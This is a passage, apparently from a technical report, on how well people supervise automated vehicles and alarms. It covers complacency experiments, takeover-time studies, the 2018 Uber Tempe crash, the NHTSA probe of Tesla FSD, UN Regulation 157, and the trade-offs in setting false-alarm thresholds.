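In the 1993 experiment, the software caught about 72% of faults on average and left the other 28% to the person. People with consistent software missed 67% of the faults left to them, so the person and software together missed about 19% of all faults. With inconsistent software, people missed only 18% of the faults left to them, and the combined miss rate fell to about 5%. Because the software's average reliability was the same in both cases, the whole difference came from how many faults the people missed.

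The 1992 report gives the lower of the two reliability levels as 56.25%, while a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives it as 52%. The 1992 figure must be right, because it is 9 out of 16, and no whole number of faults out of 16 comes to 52%. The error hardly matters here, since using 52% would give team results of about 20% and 5%.

The formula also shows that a more reliable machine reduces total misses, even if its supervisor becomes less watchful, as long as the supervisor's miss rate grows by a smaller factor than the machine's failures shrink. Total misses stayed the same for the lane-keeping camera in the previous section because both factors were five. These invented figures apply the same fivefold improvement to two different supervisors.

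| | Machine catches | Person catches, of the rest | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre supervisor, old machine | 90% | 80% | 2% |
| Mediocre supervisor, new machine | 98% | 50% | 1% |
| Excellent supervisor, old machine | 90% | 99% | 0.1% |
| Excellent supervisor, new machine | 98% | 90% | 0.2% |

Even if a mediocre supervisor stopped looking altogether after the upgrade, the team would miss 2%, the same as before. An excellent supervisor can get much worse, and a slip from catching 99% of failures to catching 90% is enough for the team to miss twice as many as before. Upgrades therefore need the most scrutiny where people currently catch nearly everything.

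The human detection rate in this formula has to come from faults that the machine missed. Heavy rain or low sun can keep both a camera and a driver from seeing a hazard, so a rate measured on ordinary faults will be too high. The formula also counts every fault equally, but a system that misses fewer faults may do more harm if its remaining failures all occur in the most dangerous situations.

### Failures that come only once

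People in the complacency experiments saw a failure every few minutes and came to expect them, but a driver may see only one a year. Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in a session. People were less likely to catch the failure when it came late in the session than when it came early.

Dick de Waard and colleagues (1999) ran a comparable test in a driving simulator. People rode in an automated car on an automated highway. When a vehicle merged in front of them, the automation did not respond, and the driver needed to brake. About half the drivers did not take over, even though they had not had months to get used to the system and had no phone to look at.

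Testing people with a single unexpected failure gives the most realistic estimate of a miss rate, but it takes many participants because each person can be surprised only once. If n people each face one such failure and nobody misses it, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Sixty drivers without a miss would show only that the rate is probably below 5%. To support a claim that drivers miss no more than one failure in 200, a carmaker would need to test about 600 drivers with no misses. Simulator tests are rarely large enough to show that a miss rate is very low, though even a small test can reveal a high one.

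### Six to eight weeks on real roads

Evidence from ordinary motorways looks milder than the simulator results. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) followed 30 drivers who had never used partial automation. The University of Utah team did the study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research charity, and lent each driver a Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo or Nissan from model year 2017 or 2018 for six to eight weeks of commuting.

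Before and after those weeks, each person drove two highways near Salt Lake City, both by hand and with the automation on. A device taped to the forearm buzzed every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button against the wheel. The idea is that people respond more slowly when driving takes up more of their attention.

| Road | When | By hand | Partial automation | Difference |
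|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight, busy (I-15) | Before | 431 ms | 476 ms | 45 ms |
| Straight, busy (I-15) | After | 419 ms | 439 ms | 20 ms |
| Curving, mountainous (I-80) | Before | 435 ms | 483 ms | 48 ms |
| Curving, mountainous (I-80) | After | 434 ms | 479 ms | 45 ms |

Strayer and colleagues found that partial automation at first made driving more demanding, contrary to its makers' intent. After weeks of practice, more than half of the extra demand had disappeared on the straight road, but almost none had on the mountain road. They concluded that drivers at first gave the road more attention than when driving by hand, then gave it less than before where the driving was easy. Their brain recordings showed no effect of automation or practice.

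Drivers may have responded slowly at first because the controls were unfamiliar, and faster later because they had gained skill, not because they were neglecting to supervise the car. A researcher also sat in the car throughout, which would make most people more careful. More importantly for estimating a miss rate, the buzzes came every few seconds, whereas failures are rare, and the researchers did not stage any failures. The experiment measured how much spare attention drivers had, so it can't be used to calculate how many failures they would have missed, and it doesn't contradict the simulator studies.

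The commuting weeks are more informative about habits. Drivers used the automation more than 70% of the time, and less when conditions were difficult. Once a week the researchers told them to leave it off for the day, which gave a fairer comparison than the stretches where drivers had chosen to steer themselves. Drivers turned to their phones and other distractions more as the weeks went on, but they did so with or without the automation. The cars also issued more warnings about inattention or hands off the wheel as the weeks passed. A carmaker can watch for that in its own data, and a rising number of warnings per hour among established users is a reason to measure the miss rate again. (Cameras that record where drivers look give more direct evidence.)

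### Is complacency an explanation?

Some safety researchers would drop the word "complacency" altogether. In papers from the early 2000s, Sidney Dekker, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods criticized it as a folk concept, an everyday term that seems to explain a behavior but only renames it. For example, an investigator may say that an officer missed a warning through complacency, then cite the missed warning as evidence of complacency. Such a claim is almost impossible to disprove, and it blames the operator's character when the display, the workload or the staffing might deserve more attention.

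Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a miss shows complacency only if the person was checking less often than an ideal supervisor would have. Someone with three tasks can look at only one at a time, so even an ideal supervisor will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure comes. Most experimenters never worked out how often an ideal supervisor would check. In the 1993 experiment, people had been told to concentrate on the other two tasks, and they may have missed many of the failures just because they did as they were told.

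Parasuraman replied, with Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens in 2008 and with Manzey in 2010, that researchers infer complacency by comparing groups who do the same tasks with different automation, not from a single miss. Where possible, they also track people's eyes to see how often each group checks. Such a comparison can also show no complacency, as Thackray and Touchstone's did, so the claim can be disproved.

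The 1992 report provides a better reply to Moray and Inagaki than the general one does. The people who caught most of the failures did no worse at tracking or fuel management than those who missed most of them. Since the extra checking apparently didn't hurt their performance on those tasks, it is hard to defend the other group's neglect of the gauges as a sensible trade-off. With only 24 people, a small drop in performance could go undetected, but probably not one large enough to justify missing two failures in three.

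Critics of the term "complacency" have a stronger case when it is used in accident reports. The term can fairly describe a measured difference between two groups, but it doesn't explain a single crash until the investigator has established how often the person was checking, how often the risk required checking, and what made checking less likely.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, was driving itself with one employee at the wheel to supervise. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. The operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and looked up about a second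 before the car hit her.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because of the phone. It also faulted Uber's risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of adequate ways to address what the Board called automation complacency.

The operator in Tempe was looking away from the road, whereas Mackworth's watchers missed the jump while looking at the clock, so this was not a vigilance decrement in his sense. Because of this difference, miss rates from the laboratory are likely to be too low for test operators. Greenlee's team took away drivers' phones and watches and had them watch for 40 minutes, but a test operator drives a familiar loop for a whole shift with a phone within reach.

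Uber had also removed other chances to catch the failure. Some months before the crash, it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. It also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In the team formula, a second person and an independent brake are additional factors to multiply by, and each would have lowered the chance of missing a hazard. Without them, catching anything the software missed depended on one person's attention. Uber could have checked how attentive the operator was, because a camera in the car recorded the operator, but its managers rarely reviewed the video.

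Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two employees in each car and left the Volvo's emergency braking on.

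## Estimating how quickly and how well a driver can take back control

Most researchers measure how a driver takes back control with a single number, the takeover time. It runs from the request to take over (or from the hazard, if there is no request) to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. Whether the car hits something also depends on what the driver has understood by that moment and how well they drive afterwards.

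### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading a phone when the car sounds a chime. The driver has to notice the chime, look up at the road, put the phone down, and move their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedal. They also have to understand the traffic around them, choose between braking and changing lanes, act, and then steady the car.

Some of these steps overlap. Drivers can reach for the wheel before they have found the hazard, because holding the wheel is the right response to almost any alarm. It is harder to understand the scene quickly. A driver can see a stopped lorry in one glance ahead, but has to check a mirror to see whether the next lane is free, and needs longer still to judge the speed of a car coming up behind. A driver can therefore have both hands on the wheel within two seconds and still steer into another car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated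 driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites several experiments in which drivers who were short of time or mentally busy took over quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

Driving can stay worse than normal even after the hazard has passed. In simulators, people who have just come out of automated driving control the car less well, respond later and swerve harder. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, in *Automation Aftereffects*, note that it is unclear how far this carries over to real roads. (Skill lost over months of automated driving is a separate problem.)

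### What 129 studies measured

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies gave 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The shortest was 0.69 seconds, and the longest was 19.79 seconds, from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The standard deviation describes how much conditions differed, so it doesn't show how many individual drivers need more than, say, four seconds.

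The most reliable comparisons are those made within a single experiment, where everything else stayed the same.

| Comparison | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, compared with less | 1.35 s slower |
| Using a hand-held device | 1.33 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s faster |
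| Request to take over, compared with no request | 0.58 s faster |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request only (five studies or fewer) | 1.41 s faster |

Drivers take back control much faster when the situation is urgent, because those who have time use it, for example to check the mirrors or adjust their seating position. Across all the studies, the average was 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most eight seconds away or people had been told to react as fast as possible, and 3.95 seconds when there was little or no urgency. An average can therefore be long because the drivers were careful, or short because they faced an emergency. Zhang and colleagues advise designers to give drivers more time instead of aiming for a low average.

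Practice makes most published takeover figures look too good. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the recorded takeovers were not their first that day. A driver on the road may not have had to take over for months. Only five of the studies used a real car.

### Why the slowest drivers matter most

Crashes come from drivers who take too long to respond, but an average takeover time doesn't show how many there are. Suppose 95 of 100 drivers take over in about two and a half seconds and the other five never respond. Experimenters would normally report an average of about two and a half seconds, leaving out the five because they have no takeover time to record.

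The pooled data allow a rough estimate of how slow the slower drivers are. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, the mean was 1.123 times the median, so a mean of 2.72 seconds corresponds to a median of about 2.4. Reaction times usually have a long tail on the slow side. If they follow a lognormal curve, a common choice for such data, the ratio of mean to median also fixes the spread, σ:

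mean ÷ median = exp(σ²/2), so σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) ≈ 0.48

95th percentile = 2.4 × exp(1.645 × 0.48) ≈ 5.3 seconds

By this estimate, one driver in 20 needs more than 5.3 seconds, over twice the median, and one in 100 needs more than about seven. The real figures are probably higher, because the estimate leaves out people who never responded and includes many who had practised. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to decide how much time is safe, and that warning also applies to percentiles derived from them.

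A carmaker measuring takeover times for its own system should surprise each driver only once, count anyone who doesn't respond as a failure, and report the slow percentiles. It should also record how close the car came to the hazard and how hard the driver braked or swerved. Even 100 drivers are too few to estimate the slowest 1% reliably, because the estimate would depend on one person.

### A worked example at 74 mph

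A car at 74 mph covers 33 metres every second. Hard braking on a dry road slows it by about 7 metres per second every second, so the braking distance is 33² ÷ (2 × 7), or 78 metres.

| Driver | Takeover time | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.4 s | 79 m | 78 m | 157 m |
| Slow (1 in 20 is slower still) | 5.3 s | 175 m | 78 m | 253 m |

Suppose a car travelling at 74 mph alerts the driver to take over 157 metres before a stationary lorry. The median driver stops just short of it. The slow driver hits it at full speed after 4.8 seconds, half a second before they would have touched the brake.

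The calculation assumes the automation keeps its speed until the driver acts, and the driver brakes fully as soon as they touch the pedal. On a wet road, where the car might slow by only 4 metres per second each second, the braking distance grows to 136 metres, and the median driver hits the lorry too. Changing lanes may take less room than stopping, but it is safe only if the driver already knows the next lane is clear.

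### When no request comes

In a requested takeover, an alarm alerts the driver to the problem and signals when to act. In a silent failure, the system neither detects nor announces the problem, so the driver has to find it. Most of the evidence is about requested takeovers, the easier case. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from takeovers without a request. Comparisons within experiments suggest that drivers do better with an alarm. Although takeovers without a request were faster on average across studies (2.40 seconds, against 2.75), this is probably because those studies mostly tested partial automation, with drivers who were already supposed to be watching the road.

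In the simulator experiment reported in *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers responded to hazards later, and with less time left before a collision, when they supervised hands-off partial automation than when they drove manually.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers on a Swedish test track. In two of them, 76 drivers supervised a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes and seemed to drive itself almost perfectly, though a safety driver in the back seat was really in charge of it. The researchers had told participants about the system's limits, including that they might have to deal with objects in the lane, and reminded them to watch the road whenever they looked away too much. Then the car in front suddenly changed lanes and revealed either a garbage bag or a stationary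 inflatable car. The Volvo neither braked nor warned the driver. Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it.

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, re-examined the videos. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the other car, and reappeared when the Volvo was about three seconds away at up to 70 km/h. Every driver who avoided the object began steering at least a second before reaching it. Of the drivers who crashed, about half never steered, a third never put a hand on the wheel, and none braked.

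Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made little difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 who didn't have to. Eight of 30 drivers hit the car and 13 of 46 hit the garbage bag, almost the same share, so people didn't crash just because the bag seemed harmless.

Almost all the drivers who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. All 21 were among the 46 who reported high trust that it would handle the object, and none of the 26 with low trust crashed. But the researchers asked about trust after the event, and drivers who have just hit a parked car have a reason to say they expected their own car to brake. High trust could plausibly have caused the crashes, but this experiment can't show that it did.

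Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish a silent failure, in which the system isn't working as intended, from a limitation described in the manual. By that definition, the bag was a limitation. An investigator should record which of the two occurred, because the manual may affect who is responsible. The distinction made no practical difference to the driver, and explaining the limitation beforehand didn't prevent the crashes.

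The experiment also shows that little can be concluded from where a driver is looking at the critical moment. All but one of the drivers had their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, so a camera would have rated nearly everyone who crashed as attentive. They saw the object but didn't realise in time that they had to act. Gaze over a longer period was more informative, because about 70% of those who crashed had looked relatively little at the road ahead during the previous half-hour. High eyes-on-road figures are therefore not enough to approve a system, and the approver should also ask for a test in which drivers have to act without a prompt. The hazard is realistic, since Fords using BlueCruise hit stopped cars in two fatal crashes in 2024.

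### Takeovers on real roads

Fourteen drivers around Boston each drove a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise for a month while cameras recorded their eyes and hands. Over 5,514 miles of automated driving, the system asked them to take back the steering 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. (General Motors has updated Super Cruise since, so that rate shouldn't be applied to newer cars.)

Drivers had both hands off the wheel 78% of the time before a request to take over, but most had at least one hand on it within 1.5 seconds of the request. They began to steer after 2.4 seconds on average if they had been driving hands-free, and after 1.8 seconds if they already had a hand on the wheel. Super Cruise keeps the car centred in its lane until the driver steers, which makes this delay less dangerous.

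After a request to take back control, the share of drivers' glances at the road fell from 80% to 69%, while the share at the instrument panel rose from 6% to 24%. Drivers started to return to their usual pattern only after about six seconds. They were probably trying to find out what the system had stopped doing, since the car still controlled its own speed in 89% of the cases the researchers analysed.

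*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift of attention towards the display in a simulator experiment on conditional automation. The researchers tracked the eyes of 34 drivers in a car with a tablet that showed the system's status and told them when to take control. During takeovers, the share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet was about nine times as large as in manual driving, and they looked at the road and its surroundings about a quarter less. They also looked at the central mirror more than three times as much, as drivers should when they are working out what the traffic around them is doing. The researchers analysed handovers separately and found much the same pattern.

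Drivers who trusted the system more tended to look at the tablet for longer, but this finding relies on a single question asked at the end. Drivers also had to look at the tablet some of the time because it displayed the instructions. Both studies suggest keeping the message short and placing it close to the driver's view of the road, because reading during a takeover uses time drivers need to watch the traffic.

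Drivers usually take over from partial automation without being asked to. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models. The recordings came from cars fitted with openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, though the carmaker's own system was driving in about two thirds of them. They excluded takeovers for turns, lane changes, red lights and similar planned actions, which left 6,206 to analyse.

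In 65.6% of takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off. The median gap was only 0.08 seconds, and the driver's own braking often switches the system off. Even so, an investigator who measures the driver's reaction from the logged disengagement starts timing too late.

Wang and Zhou also tracked the time to collision, which is the gap to the car ahead divided by the speed at which that gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the one in front when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had been in the previous five. In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

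Part of this fall is simple arithmetic. If the gap is s, the closing speed is c, and the driver is slowing by b more than the car ahead, then

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + (s × b) ÷ c²

If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is three seconds. This keeps falling until the driver brakes at more than 10² ÷ 30, or about 3.3 metres per second squared, harder than the car ahead. Steady braking at half that rate would be just enough to avoid a collision, so a falling time to collision doesn't prove that the driver reacted badly. But the danger often continues after the driver has taken over, so a safety assessment shouldn't stop when the driver first touches the pedal. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of the closing cases had still not resolved after five seconds.

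They also reviewed 749 of the riskiest takeovers. In 323, the car was closing fast on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible on video but was missing, late or inconsistent in the car's recorded data. These cases look like silent failures that the driver caught, though the recordings can't show which component was at fault. A carmaker that finds such cases in its own logs should treat them as a warning, because the dataset includes only drivers who took over and leaves out any who failed to act.

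### Ten seconds at Level 3

Drivers using conditional automation are allowed to look away, so they can't be relied on to catch silent failures. The system has to detect its own limits and give the driver enough warning. In Europe, UN Regulation 157 on "automated lane keeping systems" sets the rules for such systems on motorways. The speed limit for them was originally 60 km/h and has been 130 km/h since 2023.

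When the driver needs to take back control, the system issues a transition demand and keeps driving. Within four seconds, it must step up the warning and include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system brings the car to a stop, normally by braking gently, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre. For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, it must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before that point. The car must also check that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond, so the rules don't allow sleeping.

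A driver may get less than ten seconds' warning of a danger, although people often take the ten seconds as a guarantee. A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres in that time, and no system can foresee every hazard that far ahead. If a collision is imminent, the system has to brake or swerve by itself, and after a severe fault it may begin to stop at once. The regulation uses a model of a competent and careful human driver to help decide which collisions the system should be able to prevent. In one of its scenarios, which is much like the Swedish experiment, a car ahead changes lanes and reveals a slower or stationary vehicle that a Level 3 system is responsible for avoiding.

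Ten seconds is a reasonable time to allow an awake driver to take back control. Earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues summarise found that less than seven seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver and that about ten was adequate. Super Cruise drivers, who were already supposed to be watching, needed about six seconds before their glances began to settle. Some drivers will exceed any limit, so the automatic stop matters more than the exact number of seconds.

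These rules apply to very few new cars. Germany approved Mercedes' Drive Pilot for speeds up to 95 km/h in late 2024, but Mercedes has since turned to supervised systems. The UN regulation doesn't apply in the United States, so it wouldn't cover the system General Motors plans to sell there in 2028.

### Tesla's cameras and late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a partial automation system that relies on cameras. Its software is supposed to alert the driver when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view, and NHTSA is investigating whether that alert comes in time.

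NHTSA opened the case in October 2024, after a 2021 Model Y using FSD struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers more than 3.2 million cars with FSD, from model years 2016 to 2026, according to CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026) reports that the number of crashes under review had risen from four to nine. NHTSA found that the software either did not recognise the poor visibility or gave no alert "until immediately before the crash occurred".

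An alert that late is little better than none, because the median driver in the worked example, travelling at 74 mph, needs 157 metres to stop for a stationary vehicle. That distance is 4.8 seconds of travel at that speed, and the slow driver needs 7.7 seconds. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes NHTSA as finding further crashes in which FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A driver looking through the same fog or glare may not have seen the vehicle either.

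Newsday (2026) reports that Tesla has updated the software and told regulators that three of the nine crashes would not have happened with the newer version. NHTSA thinks there may be more crashes than Tesla has reported, because gaps in the company's data made crashes hard to identify.

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests for information, according to an Electrek report relayed by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技 in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). One is for material related to an internal document whose title translates roughly as "Radar saves us". Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. NHTSA is also examining a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its sound. That change deserves scrutiny because, in the takeover experiments, drivers who got only a visual request responded more than a second later than those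 who also heard or felt one. Tesla had until 12 August to reply or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. The investigation appears to be still open as of early December 2026.

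## Setting alarms and matching trust to reliability

Drivers respond sooner to an alert they can hear or feel, but only while they still trust it. Every false alarm gives them a reason to ignore the next alert, but if designers make the system less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more real hazards. The best setting depends on how rare the hazard is and how people respond to an alarm they only partly trust.

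### Trust and what people do with it

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is a behavior. People's beliefs about a machine shape their trust, and trust shapes what they intend to do, but circumstances can keep them from doing it. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because switching it on takes too long.

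Trust can match a machine's abilities on average but be too high or too low in particular conditions. Suppose a lane-keeping camera rarely fails in dry weather but often fails in rain. A driver who trusts it almost equally in both has what Lee and See call poor resolution, because a large change in the camera's ability produces only a small change in trust. They also say trust should be specific to each function, so good emergency braking is no reason to trust the same car's steering.

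The usual terms for using automation badly come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, as the *Royal Majesty*'s officers did. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it, as in Lee and See's example of paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without regard for how this affects the people still doing it. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so an investigator who finds either should also look at the design.

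Asking people how much they trust a system doesn't show whether they use it well. *Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments in which 371 people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow, using forecasts that were either 70% or 90% reliable. People reported high trust at both levels, but they tended to follow the 90% reliable forecasts less than they should have. A company that surveys its users about trust should also log how often they act on true alarms, how long they take, and how often they mute the alarm.

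### Why most alarms can be false

An alarm sounds when a measurement, such as the estimated risk of a collision, passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazards but produces more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better sensors or software can reduce both missed hazards and false alarms at once.

The share of alarms that are true depends on the hit rate H, the false alarm rate F, and the share of cases in which the hazard is present, p:

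share of alarms that are true = (p × H) ÷ [p × H + (1 − p) × F]

Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 1,000 cases, and an alarm catches 99% of hazards and sounds in only 1% of harmless cases. Then

(0.001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

About 9% of the alarms are true, even though the system is right in 99% of all cases. If a developer tested the same system on a set of cases where half contained the hazard, 99% of its alarms would be true, so results from such a test are a poor guide to how reliable the alarms will seem in use.

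In the next table, the alarm's sensitivity stays the same (a d′ of about 4.65) and only the threshold changes. The table covers a million cases, 1,000 of them hazards.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Hazards missed | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 1 | 2% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 59 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 175 | 89% |

To choose between the rows, a designer has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed hazard. The 1% row is best if the number is 1,000, and the 0.1% row is best if it is 100.

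That calculation assumes people act on every alarm. If 91% of alarms are false and people therefore ignore one true alarm in ten, they miss another 99 hazards, for a total of 109. The 0.1% setting misses 59 if people act on all its alarms. A threshold that misses fewer hazards in the calculation can therefore miss more in use, and the designer can't tell without measuring how people respond. Parasuraman and Riley thought false alarms were a common cause of disuse, and that designers often set thresholds without considering how rare the hazard was.

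Air traffic control has the same problem. Software called Conflict Probe warns US controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) analysed its accuracy for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), using recorded traffic from Washington and Chicago with flight times shifted to create conflicts. The software caught more than 90% of the conflicts, but only 10% to 12% of its alerts were true. After engineers adjusted the algorithm, the best versions reached 20% to 25%. For Washington, false alerts fell from about nine for each true one to about four. Controllers generally thought the original software gave too many false alerts, and the FAA was wary of putting it on the main radar display.

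### False alarms and misses change different behaviour

People can depend on an alarm in two ways. They can act when it sounds, which researchers call compliance, and they can choose not to check the raw data while it is silent, which researchers call reliance (a narrower meaning than Lee and See's). In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 half-minute trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. Some students had no aid and some had a perfect one. The others had an aid that was right in 60% of trials. The aid's errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for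 another. The researchers told each group which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Detection of gauge failures (d′) | Response time when an alarm was true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.41 s |
| False alarms | 2.04 | 1.69 s |
| Misses | 2.61 | 0.37 s |

Students whose aid gave false alarms still responded to 93% of the true alarms, but they took four times as long as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Students whose aid missed failures responded at once when it did sound, but they tracked the target less well because they had to keep looking at the gauge.

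The theory was wrong in one respect, because false alarms also harmed tracking, even when the aid was silent. Tracking error was roughly twice that of students with the perfect aid. This fits an earlier eye-tracking study, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), in which frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the raw data. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more damage overall than misses.

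Designers shouldn't take that as a general rule. The false-alarm aid sounded in 72 of 80 trials, which few people would tolerate outside a laboratory, and each condition had only eight students. False alarms are also hard to overlook, whereas a person may never notice a miss. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, made both errors equally noticeable in a drone-monitoring task with 68 people. Trust fell by a similar amount with either error, but people complied more with the aid that missed hazards and relied more on the one that gave false alarms. The spillover in the earlier experiment may therefore have occurred partly because the false alarms were so conspicuous. The result is also a good reason not to substitute a trust questionnaire for logs of behaviour, since two groups that reported similar trust adjusted their behaviour in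 opposite ways.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007) found contrary evidence in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*. Student pilots did a tracking task while using a traffic alert, and they did better when false alarms outnumbered misses four to one than when the two were equal. A moderate surplus of false alarms may be the right choice for a hazard as serious as a mid-air collision, especially if the pilot can check each alarm at a glance.

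### Is there a cut-off at 70%?

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) produced the best-known estimate of how reliable an aid must be before it helps. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither. They then fitted a straight line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%), and below that point an aid was more likely to hurt performance than to help it.

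Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with the size of each effect in place of a score for statistical significance. They dropped several studies that had no proper comparison with unaided work, including the 1993 complacency experiment, and added three others. Their fitted line, from 34 comparisons in 12 studies, was

effect of the aid, in standard deviations = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The fitted line crosses zero at 65% reliability, close to the earlier figure. But the confidence interval runs from 39% to 72%, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between results. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse. Both came from one research group using similar flying tasks, and without them the crossing point can't be estimated.

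How much an aid helps seems to depend at least as much on the task as on the aid's reliability. In one study, an aid that was 67% reliable improved people's performance in a simple visual search by about three standard deviations. In another, people had to operate a drone while watching its instruments, and an aid that was 64% reliable worsened their performance by up to 0.8 standard deviations.

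Reliability also depends on what the analyst counts. Conflict Probe was 96% reliable in Washington's cases if every pair of aircraft that passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet without a conflict or an alert counted as a success, but 19% reliable if none of those pairs counted. The first figure is far above the supposed cut-off and the second is far below it. If correct silences count as successes, an alarm that never sounds is 99.9% reliable for a hazard present in 1 of 1,000 cases.

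Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that an aid with 60% reliability didn't improve people's detection of signals, while aids with 85% and 96% did. This fits a crossing point somewhere between 60% and 85%. But people gave the better aids far too little weight and lost most of the benefit of the best one, so an aid can easily pass the 70% test and still help much less than it could.

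An approver considering an aid that is 70% reliable should ask for evidence that people do better with it than without it. For an aid that is 95% reliable, the approver should ask for the same evidence, plus the aid's hit rate and the share of its alarms that will be true given how often the hazard actually occurs.

### Long runs and first failures

Most people learn how far to trust a machine by using it. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, repeatedly asked people how much they trusted the system during simulated automated drives. Trust rose as the drive went on, dropped after a malfunction, and recovered while the car drove without further trouble. Trust did not drop among drivers who had been told beforehand about the system's limits.

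It is good for trust to recover after a one-off malfunction, but if the same fault will return on the next wet night, the driver has gone back to trusting the car too much. The informed drivers' steadier trust is not evidence that they watched the road more carefully. On the Swedish test track, explaining the Volvo's limits didn't prevent the crashes.

Drivers also can't learn from experience how much to trust a system that seldom fails. Someone who commutes for an hour each working day takes more than a year to reach 300 hours of automated steering. If it hasn't failed in that time, the driver can conclude only that it probably fails less than once in 100 hours. If the true rate is one failure in 500 hours, 55% of drivers will see no failure in their first 300 hours. Nothing in their own experience suggests that the car will ever follow the wrong line, and the first failure comes when their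 trust is at its highest.

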